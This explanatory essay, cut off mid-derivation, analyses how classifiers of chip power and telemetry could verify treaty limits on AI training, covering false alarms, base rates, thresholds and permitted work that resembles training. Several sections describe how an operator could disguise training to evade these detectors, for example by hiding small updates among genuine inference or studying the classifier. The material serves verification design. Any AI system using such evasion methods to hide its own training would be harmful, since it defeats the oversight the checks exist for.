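# False alarms and detection thresholds when compute classifiers can trigger inspections

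## How a flagged computing job could become an accusation between states

In arms control, verification means checking that states keep their promises to one another. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs, though none is in force. Verification would rely partly on a workload classifier, which is software that identifies the kind of job a chip is running based on its power use and similar external signals.

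Any classifier will sometimes flag innocent work. A false alarm that might take an engineer an hour to resolve inside one company could lead a government to demand to send inspectors into another state's data centre. Setting the classifier's threshold is therefore a diplomatic question as well as a technical one.

### Why an agreement would limit training and allow inference

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, without changing them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its *Summary* of verification methods gives the usual reason for regulating training, which is that the most capable models tend to come from the largest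 training runs, so the amount of computing used in training is a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. They occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, as Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI chips. Once training ends, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. A rule aimed at training therefore catches a dangerous model while it still depends on a few large sites. By contrast, inference is how people benefit from existing models, and few states would agree to stop using data centres they had paid for.

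*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, bans training above set limits. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a scheme which restricts large training runs but allows inference needs a way to tell the two apart on the monitored hardware. Counting chips is not enough, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

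Training a model differs physically from running one. Training requires calculating how each weight should change, which Rahman and Tajdari estimate takes about twice the work of running the model forwards, so training uses roughly three times the energy for the same amount of text. Large training runs also need heavy traffic between chips. A classifier can measure these differences, but they indicate training of any size, including a hospital adapting an existing model to its own records, whereas an agreement would forbid only training above a limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues are concerned only with the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

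As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI training, and governments are a long way from one. In late September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, in which the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, and Beijing calls it "AI". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He later said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military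 SI* noted that no written statement included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The incident channel has no agreed trigger, and the specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect it to grow into comprehensive governance of AI. American companies have promised Washington that they will hire external auditors by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported, but that domestic accord gives other states no right to inspect.

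### From a signal to an inspection

Suppose two states had signed an agreement, and one of them, the host, had declared a large data centre as an inference site. An accusation would start with a measurement. One source is telemetry, the readings a chip takes of itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari sample nine of these readings once a second, and none reveals the model, its data or its code. But the operator's software collects the readings, so a state with something to hide could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp raise this objection in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and instead use a probe that the verifier owns, attached to the chip's power supply.

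The classifier scores each stretch of signal. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned from labelled recordings of training, inference and other work, and its score is an estimated probability that the chip is training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a detector only to recordings of work that the operator had declared. A high score from Kimpson's detector means that the chip is doing something unlike its declared work, which may have nothing to do with AI. The host state therefore has to answer whether a job was training under the first method, but has to account for every unusual job under the second.

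The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a job as training. Its practical effect depends on whether each verdict covers a few seconds of signal, a whole job or a whole site. A monitor that classifies each five-second stretch separately produces 17,280 verdicts per chip per day. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted stretches, a chip doing only permitted work generates about 170 false flags a day. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches score above the threshold. An agreement about runs on thousands of chips would also need rules for combining alarms from many chips into one finding about a job.

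Up to this point, software makes all the decisions, using rules that people set beforehand. It flags a job that looks like training, but the flag is not yet an accusation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check civil nuclear programmes. An anomaly starts an investigation, and the operator may have an innocent reason for it, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

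From this point, governments or an inspectorate that answers to them make the decisions, starting with whether the flag warrants a question. If it does, the mildest step is a clarification request, which is a formal question to a state about an anomaly. This comes before any demand for an inspection. The host state could answer with records or agree to replay, in which the parties re-run a recorded sample of the job on trusted machines to check what it was. MIRI lists replay among the possible methods.

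If the answer doesn't persuade the asking state, that state could request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a place it suspects. The chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties already contain procedures for inspection on request, and the 2025 draft text also mentions challenge inspections. The visit would follow managed access rules, which let the inspected side protect its secrets while inspectors investigate one specific question.

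None of these steps requires anyone to prove a violation. Baker and colleagues observe that a party in breach might refuse to cooperate, and that others could presume a violation from the refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a breach. Either way, the host must show that the flagged activity was lawful under the agreement, and it bears the consequences if it cannot. A state that cannot explain a job without opening its most valuable model to inspectors would then look much like a state that is cheating. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would prevent the state that raised the suspicion from taking the last step alone.

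### Why one threshold cannot cure both errors

A false alarm is permitted work that a classifier flags, and a miss is forbidden training that it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of real training that it flags. Under an agreement that forbids only large training runs, small runs are permitted work, so even a perfect detector of training would produce false alarms.

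Write *s* for a job's score and τ for the threshold. The two rates are then

$$D(\tau)=P(s>\tau\mid\text{forbidden training}),\qquad F(\tau)=P(s>\tau\mid\text{permitted work}).$$

Raising τ removes both false alarms and correct flags, so *F* and *D* fall together; lowering it raises both. No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed detections, because the scores of forbidden and permitted jobs overlap. In Kimpson's measurements, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The narrow overlap came from the opening seconds of declared runs. An operator who disguises training as permitted work is trying to widen it.

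A better signal or a second, independent check can separate the two sets of scores. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and the preferred balance depends on who sets it. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to catch every run, and a cloud provider to set the threshold higher to avoid flagging its customers' legitimate work. In an agreement between rivals, each state would be both the regulator of the other's data centres and the operator of its own.

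### How much a flag proves

Even a very accurate classifier can produce flags that are mostly false, if violations are rare. The base rate is how common violations are among all the jobs examined, and Bayes' rule combines it with the two error rates. In words, the share of flags that are real equals the number of real flags divided by the number of all flags. In symbols, with *V* for "this job is a violation" and *A* for "the classifier flags it",

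$$P(V\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid V)\,P(V)}{P(A\mid V)\,P(V)+P(A\mid \text{not }V)\,P(\text{not }V)}.$$

Here *P*(*V*) is the base rate, *P*(*A* | *V*) the detection rate and *P*(*A* | not *V*) the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 computing jobs, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation, with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic about the classifier's accuracy. The classifier would flag 99 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 permitted jobs. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, about 9 per cent, would mark real violations, and the rest would wrongly implicate a state.

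Few flagged jobs are real violations, mainly because there are so many innocent jobs. Catching all 100 violations would still leave the share at about 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, with detection unchanged, would raise it to about half.

Nobody would know the base rate in this calculation, and it would not stay fixed. Shavit models the inspected party as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. If so, setting a high threshold to spare innocent states would make violations more common. The 99 per cent detection rate is also doubtful, because a violator would choose the disguise that the classifier handles worst. Tests in 2026 found that some disguises cut detection to well below 99 per cent.

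### What each error costs

A false alarm that leads to an inspection, or even a replay, brings outsiders close to a model's weights, training data and code. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, and the host may suspect that its rival raised the query to gain that access. A state accused in public might demand an inspection in return, or withdraw cooperation on something unrelated. Over time, if ten flags in eleven come to nothing, the host can cite that record against the monitor, even when the eleventh flag is real. The false-alarm rate also determines how often inspectors must investigate, and inspectors who have found nothing for months look less hard the next time.

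If a classifier misses a violation, the agreement continues after one side has stopped keeping it. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A missed violation puts a compliant state in that position without its knowledge. The damage may also be irreversible, since inspectors who arrive after the training run has ended cannot recall copies of the weights.

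Misses are hard to count as well. Kimpson found that if an operator ran training while the verifier was recording its examples of permitted work, the monitor could afterwards miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work. To the verifier, this looks the same as compliance. Officials who review such a monitor after a few years would have records of every false alarm, including the diplomatic correspondence, and almost nothing on the misses. They would be under pressure to raise the threshold.

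## Two classifiers tested in 2026 and their false alarms

How quickly a record of false alarms builds up depends on the classifier. In 2026 two pairs of researchers built classifiers to detect training and tested them against operators who try to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, published in June, uses readings that chips already report about themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp's, published in September in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, uses a probe outside the chip. Both pairs report an accuracy of 97 or 98 per cent. The first paper covers the false-alarm rate in one sentence, and the second covers it in part of an appendix.

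### Nine readings and two questions

NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, builds counters into its products that report what the chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory the job occupies, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and how much data the chip sends to and receives from the host computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip. A competing method that reads more detailed counters makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which no operator would accept for continuous monitoring.

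For each 30-second window of readings, the classifier computes 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. A random forest, which here is a set of 400 decision trees each built from a random part of the examples, then scores the window. The score is roughly the average of the trees' votes.

One forest uses all 166 numbers to separate AI work from everything else, such as video rendering or scientific simulation. A second forest then classifies the AI work as training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari excluded the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed from the second forest's inputs, so it relies on patterns over time. These levels differ between chip types, and an operator could adjust them to make training look like inference.

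The data for building and testing the classifier came from 1,404 jobs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to current data-centre models. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. Many jobs repeated the same program on different hardware. The 537 runs of permitted work came from fewer than 60 distinct programs, which matters for the false-alarm rate.

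Training stands out physically because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An operator can spread that energy over a longer period or train less, but cannot remove it and still change the weights. Energy is weaker evidence for a verifier who does not know how much text the chip processed, because three times as much inference would use the same energy. The second forest relies mainly on rhythm, because a training chip repeatedly runs the model forwards, calculates the changes and updates the weights. When several chips train together, Rahman and Tajdari also credit the traffic between them.

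### What a 3 per cent false-alarm rate means over a day

On 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.21 per cent accurate, with a detection rate of 98.90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on runs excluded from its training data, but that data could still include other runs of the same program. When they left out one whole program at a time, accuracy on undisguised work averaged 97.6 per cent. They also report 100 per cent accuracy on undisguised work for eight of the nine chip types, but do not reconcile this with the 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate, the only one they give.

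A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, a chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day if the errors were independent, and a site with 1,000 such chips would produce about 88,000.

If the errors were independent, a simple rule would remove nearly all of them. A monitor could flag an hour-long job only when more than half of its 120 windows scored above the threshold. An innocent job would have about four flagged windows on average and would almost never reach 61.

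The errors probably cluster in particular jobs instead. A classifier misreads a job because part of the job's signal resembles training, and the resemblance usually lasts as long as the job. Suppose the classifier misread 3 in every 100 kinds of permitted job in every window and never misread the others. The false-alarm rate per window would still be about 3 per cent, but the majority rule would flag those 3 kinds of job every time, however long the monitor watched. An operator that specialised in one of them would have to explain itself every day.

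Rahman and Tajdari give a single rate for all permitted work, so their figures cannot show whether false alarms cluster in particular programs. The collection has so few distinct programs that two the classifier always misclassified would produce roughly the whole 3.06 per cent. Kimpson's experiments with a different kind of detector support the idea of clustering. When fitted to recordings of a model generating text, a model processing prompts and an idle chip, the detector flagged only 0.6 per cent of new text-generation windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the fit, the detector flagged every window of it, although any chatbot processes a prompt before it answers.

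### Inference that falls in the training range

Rahman and Tajdari also tried a much simpler test based on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Training tends to fall within a certain range. Of the 286 inference configurations they ran on one type of data-centre chip, 101, or 35.3 per cent, fell inside that range. These failures suggest which jobs a classifier is likely to misclassify.

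Language models reading prompts at full numerical precision matched training almost exactly. Image-recognition models moved into the training range when they processed more images at once. Text generation behaved differently because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations because they were difficult cases, so 35 per cent is not a forecast for an ordinary data centre.

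A monitoring tool described in the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* has the same difficulty in everyday use. The tool sorts jobs on a computing cluster by fixed thresholds for how hard each part of the chip is working, and it has a single category for "DL [deep learning] training or large-scale inference". That is good enough for an administrator who wants to know whether expensive chips are idle.

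Rahman and Tajdari concluded that no static measure would be enough, so their classifier includes measures of change over time, such as how regularly a reading repeats and how much it varies. These measures help, since the false-alarm rate fell to 3.06 per cent on the main collection. They help least where permitted work also runs in a steady cycle.

### One real flag in 32

In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 97.39 per cent of the flagged windows really were training. That is a fact about the collection as much as about the classifier, because training made up slightly more than half of the windows. If 1 window in 1,000 were forbidden training, the same two error rates would give

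$$\frac{0.989\times 0.001}{0.989\times 0.001+0.0306\times 0.999}\approx 0.031.$$

About 3 per cent of flags would be real, or one in 32.

The score also means something different when violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as a calibrated probability of training, but they weighted their examples so that training and other work counted equally. In such a mixture, 99 of every 100 windows that score 0.99 are training, which is odds of 99 to 1. Where only 1 window in 1,000 is training, the odds are 999 times lower, or about 1 to 10, and the probability is about 9 per cent. A diplomatic note that called a job "99 per cent likely to be training" based on that score would overstate the probability by a factor of eleven.

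Rahman and Tajdari contrast a cloud provider with a regulator, which they say would prefer "catching every training run even at the cost of more false positives". Each could choose its own threshold, because changing it does not require refitting the classifier.

Their regulator resembles a national agency supervising a cloud company, where a false alarm takes up a few hours of somebody's time and the agency can ask again the next day. If a government raises a false alarm against another state, its next query will carry less weight. The same setting would also produce 88 false flags per chip per day in the government's own data centres.

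A missed violation may still be worse than these false alarms. That justifies a sensitive classifier if the first response to a flag is private and takes little effort, such as an automatic comparison with the operator's job records, but not if each flag goes straight to a foreign ministry. Rahman and Tajdari publish only one pair of error rates, so a regulator who wanted to catch 99.9 per cent of training could not tell from the paper how many more false alarms to expect.

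### When the operator has seen the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised training in five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises against the current classifier and then refitted it with examples of them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. New disguises often worked at first, and the most successful evaded the previous round's classifier 94 per cent of the time. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

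A cheating state would not hand over examples, so the more realistic test fits the classifier without one family and measures how much of that family it still detects. The average detection rate was 92.2 per cent, and five of the 20 families fell below 90 per cent. The lowest rate was 42.6 per cent, in a case where the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier, trained only a small part of the model and hid the changes among a large amount of genuine inference.

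The weight to give the 42.6 per cent figure depends on how likely an operator is to know the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the software. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, an online essay responding to their paper, argues that operators should be expected to know the classifier. States that distrust each other would each insist on inspecting the detector, so the agreement itself would give it to every potential cheat. False alarms give the host another reason to insist, since it cannot contest a flag from software it has never examined.

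The essay is right about the politics, and a negotiator should assume the other side knows the method. Its remedy is to publish the method but keep the timing of measurements secret and random. That would help against disguises that depend on knowing when a measurement window begins, but less against disguises that run continuously.

The 42.6 per cent figure also comes from three variants of one disguise on single chips. When Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training across several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it, even when they left that type of disguise out of the fitting. An agreement about very large runs would mostly deal with training across multiple chips. It may well permit adapting an existing model on a few chips, which is easier to hide.

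### A probe around the power cable

All of these results assume that the telemetry has not been falsified. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that assumption with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around a cable and detects changes in its current. They put one around the power supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre chip, and recorded the current about ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold only lowered accuracy from about 97 to 95 per cent, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

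The 930 genuine recordings made by Gargiulo and Kulp cover 25 non-AI programs and 17 families of openly available language model, each family doing inference and three kinds of training. Another 680 recordings contain training disguised in four ways. Gargiulo and Kulp also used a two-stage random forest, with 30 measures of the signal's shape and none of its absolute size. On model families left out of the fitting, it sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Answering "training" every time would have scored 55 per cent. The 97 per cent combines several kinds of mistake, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

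The clearest sign of training came at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the processor is partly idle and the current dips briefly. Inference has no such update. The classifier detected three of the four disguises at least 99 per cent of the time when the disguise being tested had been left out of the fitting. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. That disguise, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's worst case, hid small changes to the model in genuine inference. The dip still occurred, but it took up only about 1 per cent of the recording and barely affected measures taken over the full five seconds.

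### An extra rule that adds no false alarms by design

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip directly. Write *e*(*t*) for the strength of the current over each half-millisecond and *ē*(*t*) for its average over 20 milliseconds. The depth of the deepest dip in a recording is

$$d = 1-\frac{\min_t \bar e(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)}.$$

A steady signal gives a *d* near 0, and the hard disguise typically gave about 0.68. When the forest classifies a recording as inference, the rule changes the label to training if *d* exceeds a limit and most of the signal inside the dip is at low frequency. The low-frequency condition excludes pauses in which the chip is idle. The rule raised detection of the hard disguise to between 98 and 100 per cent.

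Gargiulo and Kulp set the limit at the smallest value for which the rule reclassified none of their permitted recordings as training. They acknowledge that the rule adds no false alarms on those recordings only because they chose the limit that way. Tuning and testing the rule on the same recordings understates the errors to expect on new work.

The limit is set just above the deepest dip in any of the permitted recordings, so a new piece of permitted work causes a false alarm if its dip is deeper still. If the recordings are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one has a deeper dip than all *n* before it is 1/(*n* + 1). With 420 permitted recordings, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 0.24 per cent.

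However, the 420 recordings come from 42 workloads (17 models doing inference and 25 non-AI programs), each run ten times. Gargiulo and Kulp started each run afresh, which guards against quirks of a single run, but ten runs of the same program on the same chip are still close to ten copies of one example. With 42 independent examples instead of 420, the chance of a new record is about 2.3 per cent.

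Their appendix reports a fairer test, in which they set the limit on some of the recordings and counted false alarms on the rest, keeping all repeats of a workload together. The rule then added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the classifier fitted only to honest recordings, 2.5 points to that of the classifier facing an unfamiliar disguise, and 1.4 points to that of the classifier facing unfamiliar models. All three figures are above 0.24 per cent, and the largest is close to the estimate from 42 examples.

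The 2.5-point increase in false alarms applies to the situation most like an agreement, in which inspectors know some disguises but not the one in use. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 recordings, of which 100 contain training in the hard disguise. The rule would correctly flag between 10 and 52 more of those 100, and it would also add about 2,500 false flags. Inspectors looking for one catastrophic run might accept that if a cheap technical check could clear most of the false flags, but a government that had to issue every query in its own name would not.

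Kimpson's later study avoids the tuning problem by setting the threshold on permitted work recorded on a different day from the work used for fitting. It also uses 23.4 hours of continuous current recordings instead of separate five-second ones, so alarms can be counted per hour. Under the three-of-five rule, Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, or about 2.7 per chip per day. A single event is statistically compatible with any rate from one alarm a fortnight to 15 a day. The declared work was also simple, consisting of an idle chip and one small model generating text.

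### What it costs to hide

Gargiulo and Kulp found that four of their models processed 28.1 to 69.3 per cent less text per second when training in disguise than during ordinary training of the whole model. An operator in disguise would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced training speed by 34 to 69 per cent. It also changes only a small share of the weights, which limits what the model can learn.

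Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found an overhead of similar size using a different method. Their detector uses a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre and looks for the cycle in power use that large training runs repeat about once a second. Of eight ways to hide that cycle, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. The variation did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each calculation. In small training experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

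The extra compute needed for disguise affects the choice of threshold. An operator who needs two or three times as many chip-hours must run for longer or occupy more chips, and both give the verifier more signal to examine. The verifier could then set a higher threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms, and lose less ability to detect violations by doing so. Rahman and Tajdari go further and conclude that disguise is not economically viable for the largest runs. That may be true of a company, but the *Whitebox evasion* essay points out that an actor with other motives can pay and wait, and a government that thought a model would decide a war might be willing to pay three times as much.

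### From eight chips to a data centre

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. An agreement would cover thousands of chips running for months. Scale probably makes large training runs easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. But it also creates more chances for false alarms, because every extra chip doing permitted work adds verdicts that can be wrong.

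The recordings of permitted work are also narrow. In Gargiulo and Kulp's collection, the inference recordings cover only models reading prompts, not generating text, and both collections lack much of the legitimate work that a busy data centre runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020. Their classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on an NVIDIA chip model that they had left out of the fitting, but they list chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon as untested. An agreement that included China would need error rates for Huawei's chips before anyone could set a threshold for them.

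The published false-alarm figures are hard to compare because each detector classifies something different. The last column below converts them to flags per day, assuming independent errors for the detectors that report a rate.

| Detector | What one verdict covers | False-alarm figure | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 30 seconds, one chip | 3.06% | 88 per chip |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, extra rule alone, unfamiliar disguise | 5 seconds, one chip | 2.5 points added | 432 per chip |
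| Kimpson, three windows of five | an alarm on one chip | 1 in 8.8 hours | 2.7 per chip |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated | 5 minutes, one site | 1% | 2.9 per site |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated | one day, one site | 0.1% | 0.001 per site |

At the setting in the last row, the detector raised one false alarm per site in almost three years and still caught at least 87 per cent of day-long runs that used the strongest disguise. That false-alarm rate may not hold at real sites, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and simulated the power draw. Their permitted site runs mostly inference, along with eight small training jobs. They modelled the inference as fluctuating without any steady rhythm, and such fluctuations average out over a day of monitoring. They warn that the detector picks up a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other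 work with a similar cycle will also set it off. A site that ran such work every day could be flagged every day.

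## Legitimate work that resembles training: reinforcement learning, simulation and shared clusters

Many permitted workloads repeat in a steady cycle. A weather centre may run the same calculation forwards and backwards many times to prepare a forecast. A company that improves a chatbot by reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the model. A cloud provider may also put several customers' jobs on the same chips. Any of these could set off a workload classifier day after day, and the operator would need different evidence to clear each one.

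A flag on such a job can lead to two kinds of disagreement. In a detection error, the classifier has labelled a job that changed no weights as training. In a definition dispute, both states agree on what the chips did but not on whether the agreement forbids it. Better sensors and more test data reduce detection errors, but only the text of the agreement, or a body with authority to interpret it, can settle a definition dispute.

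### Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to a set of problems, a checking program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that ordinary training reads a fixed collection of text, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new answers after every update.

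Generation is slow because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half of the training time for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four chips. In *SRT* (2026), it took 65 per cent on average across four reinforcement-learning methods for a model of the same size.

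Generation takes a larger share when answers are longer. *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70 per cent of computing resources when answers may run to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that, at the same limit, generation took 84 per cent of the time for a model trained on programming and 91 per cent for one trained on mathematics. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 per cent. All four papers propose ways to make generation more efficient, so their settings may favour cases where it dominates. Even so, the range of 50 to 95 per cent leaves little doubt that a reinforcement-learning job often spends most of its time generating answers, as a chatbot does when it serves customers.

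The generating stage of reinforcement learning is inference, so it looks like inference to a sensor. Memory speed limits it, and no weights change. The updating stage has the forward, backward and update cycle of ordinary training. *SortedRL* gives 15 to 20 minutes as the typical time for one round of generation with a model of 32 billion weights. A classifier that scores 30-second windows would therefore score 30 to 40 windows of apparent inference in a row before any updating began.

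This undermines the rule of flagging a job only when most of its windows score above the threshold. If generation takes 91 per cent of the time, at most 11 of an hour's 120 windows contain updating. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari report, about 14 of that job's windows would be flagged, far short of a majority. To catch the job, the monitor would need a limit between 14 and the four flagged windows expected from an hour of pure inference. With a limit that low, far fewer misread windows would be enough to flag a permitted job.

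An honest reinforcement-learning job also has much the same mixture of work as one method of disguising training. Rahman and Tajdari hid training by diluting it with between two and 20 times as much inference. A reinforcement-learning job that spends 84 to 95 per cent of its time generating has a ratio of inference to training between about five and 19. Their classifier detected 52 to 60 per cent of the diluted training when fitted only to undisguised work, and 87 per cent on average when fitted to other disguises. The comparison is loose, since the disguise may have switched between the two kinds of work far more often than a large job does. But inspectors who treat such a mixture as a sign of concealment would also suspect honest reinforcement learning, which is an ordinary way to improve a model.

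The classifiers' performance on a real reinforcement-learning job is unknown. Rahman and Tajdari describe none of their training runs as reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp's collection lacks text generation, the stage that takes up most of the time in such a job.

### Whether generated answers count as training

Even if the sensors worked perfectly and both states agreed that a job had spent 91 per cent of its time generating answers and the rest updating weights, they could still disagree about its size. One state might count only the updating, which is 9 of every 100 chip-hours, while the other counts the whole loop, which makes the run about 11 times as large.

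The gap is much smaller if the agreement counts calculations instead of time. Training on a token takes about three times as many calculations as generating it. If the job trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the calculations, and including it makes the run only about a third larger. Generation takes so much more time because chips do few calculations per hour while they wait for memory.

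According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has high-impact capabilities. Power meters and telemetry measure time and energy, and inspectors can convert those into calculations only if they know which stage each chip was in. An agreement that set its limit in calculations would therefore depend on the operator's records for reinforcement learning. If the limit were in chip-hours instead, the definition of the stages would matter far more.

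The dispute could arise without any cheating or misreading. Suppose the limit is 100 units of calculation and a company runs a job that uses 90 units for updating and 30 for generation. The host state counts only the updating and considers the job lawful. The other state counts all 120 units and alleges a breach. Even the most accurate classifier could not settle the dispute, because the states disagree about whether generation counts toward the limit.

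Each state would have a reasonable argument. Excluding generation treats identical calculations alike, since a company may generate the same text for a customer without limit. It also spares inspectors from having to distinguish two kinds of generation that look the same on a sensor. But the model learns from the generated answers, and Gholipour and Assuncao note that every update has to wait for them. Excluding generation would therefore let an operator use unlimited computing to produce better training material. The stronger case is for counting generation when its output feeds an update in the same job, because an operator can document that. Text that one site generates and another site trains on months later would remain a hard case under either rule.

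*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses for now on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It adds that countries may later need to cover inference or post-training, the stage in which developers refine a pre-trained model, usually including any reinforcement learning. An agreement limited to pre-training would permit most reinforcement learning, but a training classifier would still flag its updates. The classifier would be right that training was taking place, but the job would be lawful.

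A product that keeps learning from its users can also be flagged. A company could collect customers' reactions to a model's suggestions and make small updates while the service runs, which is known as online learning. Rahman and Tajdari include online learning among the disguises they test. Their classifier recognised it 57 per cent of the time when they had fitted it only to undisguised work, and every time after they had fitted it to other disguises. That is useful to a monitor, but the company would be flagged whenever it improved its product, and the flag would not show whether the updates added up to anything near the limit.

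A job can also look like training without training anything. Kimpson recorded a program that calculated every weight update and then discarded it. The detector, which flags whatever differs from the declared work, flagged every window of the recording, as it did for real training. If training is defined as changing a model's weights, the program was not training.

Records could settle several of these cases. If a job changed no weights, the operator can show this by computing a digital fingerprint of the model before and after, since the two will match. That clears the declared model, but inspectors would still need some assurance that no second model was on the same chips. For a reinforcement-learning job, the operator needs a log that links each update to the answers behind it and totals the calculations used to generate answers and update the model. Replay would take less computing than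 the job's length suggests, because inspectors who have the recorded answers can re-run an update without generating them again. However, the prompts and scoring rules may be among a company's most valuable secrets, and a host that refuses to show them may have no other way to prove the size of the run.

### Simulations that send errors backwards

Adjoint methods are the closest thing to training that many scientists do on computers. Scientists use them to adjust the inputs of a simulation so that its results match what instruments recorded. A program runs the simulation forwards, measures the mismatch, works backwards through the calculation to find how each input contributed to it, and corrects the inputs. It repeats these steps until the mismatch is small.

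Weather forecasting supplies a standard example. A forecast needs a starting state, meaning the temperature, wind and pressure everywhere at one moment, and instruments measure only part of it. In a method called 4D-Var, forecasters look for the starting state that best fits several hours of observations. Let *x*₀ be that state and let the weather model *M* carry it forward one step at a time, so that *x*ₖ₊₁ = *M*(*x*ₖ). If instruments observe the state directly, the program minimises

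$$J(x_0)=\tfrac12(x_0-x_b)^{\top}B^{-1}(x_0-x_b)+\tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{K}(x_k-y_k)^{\top}R^{-1}(x_k-y_k).$$

Here *x*_b is the previous best guess, *y*ₖ are the observations at step *k*, and the matrices *B* and *R* express how uncertain the guess and the observations are. To reduce *J*, the program runs the model forwards and then calculates an error signal λ from the last step to the first:

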